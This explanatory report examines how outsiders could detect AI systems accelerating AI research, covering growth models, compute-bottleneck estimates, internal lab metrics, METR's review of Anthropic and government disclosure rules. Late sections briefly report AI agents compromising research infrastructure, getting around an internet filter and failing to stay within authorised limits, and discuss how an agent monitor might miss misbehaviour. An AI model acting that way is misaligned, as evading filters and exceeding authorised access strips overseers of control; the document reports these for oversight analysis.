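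Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the table's example, the same speed-up would take about three years.

These estimates are weak evidence. They come partly from counts of published papers, which leave out unpublished work at AI companies and ideas borrowed from other fields. The uncertainty ranges include values below 1. The formula also assumes that a million AI researchers would finish work a thousand times as fast as a thousand researchers, although some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

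Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows why the growth in the right-hand column could not continue for long. The doubling times add up to only 41 months, by which point software would be infinitely efficient. Ord finds that growth can run away like this only if the generation time, the time AI takes to build and start using its successor, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training runs can last three months or more, and by the tenth doubling software would have to double in half that time. Developers could shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much this would help.

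Growth could be extremely fast without reaching infinity at a fixed date, and Ord gives examples of such growth that outpace any exponential. He also points out that these models account for AI researchers becoming cheaper, and therefore more numerous, but not smarter. Progress could be faster if AI also became more intelligent, though nobody has a good way to measure how much a given gain in intelligence would help.

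### What outsiders would see meanwhile

A software intelligence explosion, by definition, requires no extra chips, so chip sales, data centre construction and electricity use could stay on trend while it happened. Employment, GDP and productivity would barely change until other firms started using the new systems. Chan and colleagues expect developers to use such systems internally first, and warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders knowing.

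Capability scores would probably be the first public figures to change, but only when a developer released a model or let someone test it. The price of a given capability might also drop suddenly. If a developer released models every four months, the table's fifth doubling could begin and end between two releases.

If developers try to get many more chips, that might be a sign that AI research is speeding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper led by the economist Tom Cunningham of METR, predicts that if progress could sustain itself, extra computing power and data would become more valuable to developers. A company that noticed this would want to rent as many chips as it could. Manufacturers couldn't deliver many more for about a year, so rental prices might rise before sales did. But demand for ordinary AI products could also raise rental prices.

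### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

AI systems that do research need computing power for their experiments as well as to run. If more researchers can't easily make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, a developer that suddenly had a million AI researchers would mostly have them waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If the companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that would suggest the two are good substitutes. The estimate comes from

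$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of computing. The slope, $\sigma$, is the elasticity of substitution. When $\sigma$ is above 1, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce computing power. When it is below 1, the available computing power puts a ceiling on useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have started one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

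They estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, so a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing goes with about 28% more computing per employee. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not necessarily prevent a sharp speed-up in AI research.

But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the models they hope to improve, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. These experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries, because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

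| What researchers need besides labour | Estimate of $\sigma$ | Standard error, allowing for poor data | Could software progress explode on fixed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | 0.66 | Possibly |
| Experiments near the size of the best models | −0.10 | 0.42 | Very unlikely |

If raw computing power were all that mattered, the size of training runs should not have affected the first estimate. It did, which is some reason to prefer the second. But the second estimate relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio varied a lot. The ratio also looks doubtful, since Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and training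 compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

An intermediate case would also stop an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If computing accounts for the rest and $\sigma$ is 1, growth in AI labour counts for only a third as much when the stock of chips is fixed. The estimates of $r$ from 1.2 to 1.9 then become 0.4 to 0.63, well below 1.

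Better software might ease the bottleneck by reducing the computing power needed for each experiment and each AI researcher, so that the same chips could run more of both. That wouldn't help if developers used the savings to train larger models, because experiments near the frontier would then need more computing power too. But a developer could stop enlarging its models for a year and use the saved computing power for research.

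AI might also learn to predict from small experiments what will work at full scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. Whitfill and Wu count researchers without allowing for differences in ability, so we can learn little from their data about AI that is much better than people at choosing experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many improvements work best at large scale seems to support the bottleneck argument. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another interpretation, that developers had good reason to look for methods that exploit more computing power because they expected to have more every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for and found different methods.

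If computing power really is a bottleneck, chips remain one of the best public indicators. Automated research could still make better use of each new data centre, but progress couldn't get far ahead of construction. Progress would be fast even then, because the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

### Would AI have to leave the laboratory?

Some critics think AI lacks the necessary experience. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data for practising most work. Programming is an exception because the internet contains vast amounts of code, while for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training AI on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

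In his view, AI that learns more from each example wouldn't solve the problem, because many tasks have no examples to learn from. Nor would simulations, because AIs doing research inside a data centre couldn't check whether a simulated negotiation resembled a real one. There is no data on how customers and rivals react to a product until someone releases it. An isolated AI would therefore keep improving on its own tests without becoming much more capable elsewhere. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

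Reed's evidence is suggestive. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written code that passes the automatic checks of one popular programming test. He admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess. His argument is most convincing for work such as sales, management and diplomacy, where success depends on how people react.

AI research could speed up before the economy changes because a system that changes a training method can measure the result within hours, without needing customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up its own development, so mathematics and software might advance quickly while most office work changes slowly. A very good narrow system might also discover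 how to learn new work from little experience, although Reed doubts that it could develop such a method without varied real problems to test it on.

Other economists expect the largest effects to come from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assume that the hardware for an AI worker as productive as an average American costs $15,000. They calculate that if the economy invested at least a fifth of its output, output would grow by more than 30% a year even without further technical progress, because firms would keep expanding the workforce by buying more AI workers.

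Regulation, shortages of energy or land, and customers' preference for human service could all slow explosive growth from AI automation. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Such growth would be hard to miss, because firms would have to buy AI workers in enormous numbers before output exploded.

On either view, revenue, adoption and hiring would change before or during the largest gains in AI's abilities. If test scores rose sharply for a year while revenue stayed flat, Reed would take it as a sign that developers were getting better at tests, while someone worried about a software explosion might see it as the start of one.

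### When research and the economy feed each other

Research and the economy could also accelerate together. Better AI earns money, the money buys chips, and the chips help produce better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, combine this loop with research into software, chips and technology in general. With rounded estimates from past research, growth eventually explodes in their model if

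$$0.5f_A+f_Y+f_S+5f_h>1$$

where each $f$ is the share of tasks that AI does: $f_A$ in general research, $f_Y$ in producing goods and services, $f_S$ in software research, and $f_h$ in research on better chips. If AI did every task in software research and nothing else, the sum would be exactly 1, on the borderline. If AI also did 2% of the tasks in chip research, the sum would be 1.1. AI that did 15% of the tasks in all four areas would also pass, with a sum of about 1.13.

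Chip research matters so much because, under Moore's law, extra research on chips produced far larger gains than extra research in the economy as a whole. That may not continue as chips approach physical limits. The condition also doesn't show how soon growth would accelerate, and an economy that barely meets it might take decades to accelerate noticeably. Even so, a software-only explosion looks like a special case in the model. If automation spread to several areas at once, each could need far less of it, and outsiders would see chips improve faster and investment rise.

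### Are the loops strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to measure how close AI research is to a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which better AI speeds up progress even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. This is a weaker condition than an explosion, since the acceleration could be mild or temporary. It requires

$$\text{returns to research}\times\text{research gain per ECI point}\times 6.5>1.$$

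The 6.5 is roughly how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when its training becomes 2.7 times as efficient. The paper sets the returns to research, the same quantity as $r$, at 1 because it assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

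For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was uncertain and perhaps zero. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 0.09,$$

or about 9% a point. Reaching 15% would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough, but that they are getting stronger.

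The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't speed up everything else in research. If the true gain was twofold, the result would be about 4% per point, far below the threshold.

Other assumptions give less reassuring results. If $r$ is 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, which is below the 9% a point implied by a fourfold gain. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 17% a point, above even the 15% threshold. So the calculation is fair evidence that AI research was not sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026, but poor evidence about how long that will last. METR's later judgement that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed doesn't show whether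 the acceleration had become self-sustaining, because AI can speed up research a lot without each gain leading to a larger one.

The calculation leaves out the loop through revenue and chips, which Cunningham and his co-authors expect to be slower. They think this loop is plainly operating already for individual companies, since a developer with a better model can afford more chips and data.

An early acceleration could also be a false alarm. AI may be very good at improving one part of AI research, such as the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already gets half of what the chips can deliver, perfecting it would only double efficiency. Progress would speed up briefly, then slow down until AI learned to improve the other parts. In its first months, such a spurt would look the same from outside as an intelligence explosion.

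The table sets out what each view implies for the public data. These are inferences from the arguments, not published predictions.

| View | Likely to move first | Likely to move late | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software improves itself on existing chips | Capability scores, then the price of a given capability | Chip sales, revenue, jobs, GDP | Progress slows whenever growth in computing power slows |
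| A shortage of computing power limits research | Chip orders, data centres, capital spending | Jobs, GDP | Progress speeds up sharply on a nearly fixed stock of chips |
| AI has to learn from wide use | Revenue and business adoption, then hiring | GDP, productivity | A model with few users turns out to be good at unfamiliar work |
| AI workers multiply through investment | Capital spending and revenue, then jobs and capital's share of income | Total factor productivity | AI can do most jobs, but firms buy little of it |
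| Research and the economy accelerate together | Capital spending, revenue and chip performance, all within a few years | GDP | Revenue soars while chips and models improve no faster |
| Gradual takeoff, as Christiano describes it | Revenue and adoption, then GDP growth well above normal for several years | One-year doubling of world output | AI outperforms people at most work while GDP growth is still normal |

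## What can developers and governments see that the public cannot?

An AI developer knows how well its unreleased models perform, how much of its research is done by AI, and how it divides its computing power between experiments and customers. Outsiders learn these things months later, if at all, and usually from the developer. Governments can demand some information and already hold much more, but hardly any of it would show whether AI research was speeding up.

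Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public capability tests measure what a model can do, and that only evidence from inside a company can show how much the model speeds up AI development. Developers have also become more secretive about their released models. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the training code, size, amount of data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems.

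Unreleased models are a bigger gap in what the public can see. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. According to Rodriguez, all three were better than any model the public had seen. Anthropic had finished the earliest at least three months before METR's assessment revealed that it existed.

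### How developers measure automated research

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index". It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic calls "leading" the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

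The index measures who does the work, not how fast research goes. If the percentages represent working time and Claude did its 26% instantly, with everything else unchanged, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger speed-up would have to come partly from the work that people and Claude do together.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges two problems: there is no standard method, and using AI to evaluate work that AI produced is risky.

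OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision, according to Fortune (2026).

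By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. People still made most high-level decisions, and planning accounted for a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Those were probably often the more open-ended tasks, so the success rates may be too high.

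The reported success rate of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks of two to four hours has doubled since March, so it is hard to describe the results as flat, as Naam did. His estimate that the agents can reliably do tasks of up to 16 minutes is still a useful corrective to the word "intern".

Each company chose its own scale and graded itself, so nobody can tell from these figures whether OpenAI or Anthropic has automated more of its research.

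### Did progress at Anthropic double?

In an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR (2026) had reviewed the previous report, from February, and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's position on automated research, partly because of the small sample and the wording of a staff survey.

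METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the increase (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

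METR could answer some questions that outsiders could only argue about. When Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain its performance. METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also found, with little confidence, no sign of a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop further progress over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that second finding.

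Staff gave much higher estimates of AI's effect. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and AI's part of it alone would make progress

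$$1+0.8\times0.9\approx1.7$$

times as fast. This matters for Anthropic's safety threshold, which, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI caused the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it. With a best estimate so close to two and such a wide range, the data can't settle the matter.

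METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. The public waited almost three months for that correction, and got it only because Anthropic had given METR access.

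### What the public figures showed meanwhile

The table compares internal figures with public ones from roughly the same period.

| Figure | Source of the data | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Internal | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Daily use of AI agents by OpenAI's median researcher, at list prices | Internal | Over $600 (mid-August 2026) | $2,400 (October 2026) |
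| Anthropic's revenue run rate | Company, then unnamed sources | $14 billion (February 2026) | $65 billion (July 2026) |
| Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue | Company accounts | About $51 billion (October 2025) | $107.6 billion (October 2026) |
| Share of US firms using AI | Government survey | 18% | 22% (eight months later) |
| US output per hour | Government statistics | – | Up 2.1% in a year (third quarter of 2026) |

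Anthropic's revenue was the only public figure that rose even roughly as fast as the internal ones. That makes sense, because the models that help Anthropic's researchers write code are much like those it sells to other programmers. But revenue would also have risen quickly if customers had found Claude useful and it had been no help with AI research.

Public capability scores showed only part of the acceleration. A year of improvement at 1.9 times the old rate would have put Anthropic's models about 11 months ahead of the old trend. In November, the best public score on Epoch AI's index was about half a year ahead of its own trend. The comparison is rough because the two trends cover different companies and periods. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady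 progress. That interpretation is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

### Training pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI unintentionally tested whether outsiders would notice a slowdown. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a system it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The public learned of the pause on 18 August, when OpenAI announced it.

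On 7 August, OpenAI put further restrictions on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. If $A$ is the computing power that Astra-class models used beforehand and $O$ is the amount that other models used, then

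$$0.172\,O\approx0.85\times0.592\,A,$$

so $O$ was about 2.9 times $A$. The total therefore fell by only about 2%. Even a meter on the data centre would hardly have registered the change.

There was no reason for chip sales or capital spending to change either, because OpenAI rents most of its computing power under long contracts that a short pause doesn't cancel. Nvidia's sales kept growing. Satellite estimates of a site's capacity are the same whether its chips are busy or idle.

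In late September, after an agent in a training run got around an internet filter, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Yet the median researcher's use of agents rose by 62% in the month to October. Researchers may again have switched to models that the pause didn't cover. This internal figure would have misled anyone who used it to check whether OpenAI had slowed down.

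The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A withheld model has no public test score, price or revenue. OpenAI's run rate stayed near $50 billion from September to November, but the lack of a better product, price cuts or competition could equally explain that. Without the newspaper report, nobody could have inferred that OpenAI was holding back a model.

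### What the law lets governments see

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission could hear about one before it finishes. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that built a model only for its own research could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

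California's SB 53 applies to companies that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

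State officials could therefore get a warning within a few months, but perhaps not about the speed of research, because the law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In its review of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that research might have sped up enough to cross the company's threshold. A summary could describe the risk accurately while barely mentioning the acceleration.

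A proposed American rule would have given the government earlier notice of a very large training run, months before it began. In September 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP within the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. Like the European and Californian thresholds, the rule would have missed progress that came from better methods instead of more computing power.

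Other American records exist for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

| Record | When officials or utilities get it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence application | Before chips leave the country | Buyer, type and number of chips | Chips that stay in the United States |
| Request for a grid connection | Often years before the site opens | Location and maximum power | What the chips will do, and whether the developer has made duplicate requests elsewhere |
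| Employers' payroll reports to states | About a month after each quarter | Number of employees and their pay | Usually, what each employee does |
| Claim for the federal research tax credit | With the yearly tax return, up to nine and a half months after the year ends | Wages and rented computers used for research | Computers the company owns, and research abroad |

The tax credit is the most interesting of these, because companies can claim it for the cost of renting computers for research but not for serving customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a claim could show roughly how much they spend on computing for research, which is what outsiders most want to know about them. But the claim would arrive far too late to warn of a fast acceleration, a company might not claim the credit, and tax confidentiality law would generally stop officials from passing the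 information to an AI safety agency.

The public has learned more from disclosures required by investor-protection rules than from any of these records. Anthropic's prospectus gave a rough split of its computing costs between customers and its own work, and contained the warning about the company's safety threshold. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them, so such statements carry more weight than a blog post. OpenAI won't have to make similar disclosures until it lists its shares.

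### Proposals to publish more

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check these figures. OpenAI goes further in one respect by supporting a law that would require companies to track their progress towards AI that improves itself.

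Such figures can appear quickly. Anthropic published its August index on 17 September, less than three weeks after the month ended, whereas the first estimate of GDP takes four weeks and covers a whole quarter.

The share of computing power that a developer uses for internal research would show when it moved chips away from customers. Flat revenue can't show this reliably. A high share would be a poor warning by itself, because Anthropic already spends about two thirds of its computing budget on research, training and internal use. Separate figures for training runs, experiments and AI agents doing research would be more useful. A sustained rise in the agents' share would be closer to direct evidence that AI was taking over the research.

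Developers object that such details would help their competitors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment by saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to hide a new training method but a much weaker one to hide the percentage of computing power that goes to research, although rivals could learn something about the company's strategy even from that.

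An outside evaluator can see the details and publish only its conclusions, but then the public has to trust the evaluator. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though it depends on them for access and for free use of their models.

Companies could also manipulate the figures, especially if regulators attached consequences to them. Suppose a developer faced restrictions once AI led half of its research. It could have employees approve a few more steps in each task, which would move work from "leads" to "collaborates" while barely slowing the research. A company trying to impress investors might remove approvals so that more work counted as led by AI.

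Measures of safety work have similar problems. Anthropic reported that 6% of its research computing went to safety in one sample week in July, but a company could choose a favourable week or label ordinary research as safety work. As Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research takes a lot of staff time but few chips.

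Oversight figures can be just as ambiguous. In August, Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by its research and engineering agents. This low rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. An evaluator would have to examine some of the decisions the monitor let through to find out which.
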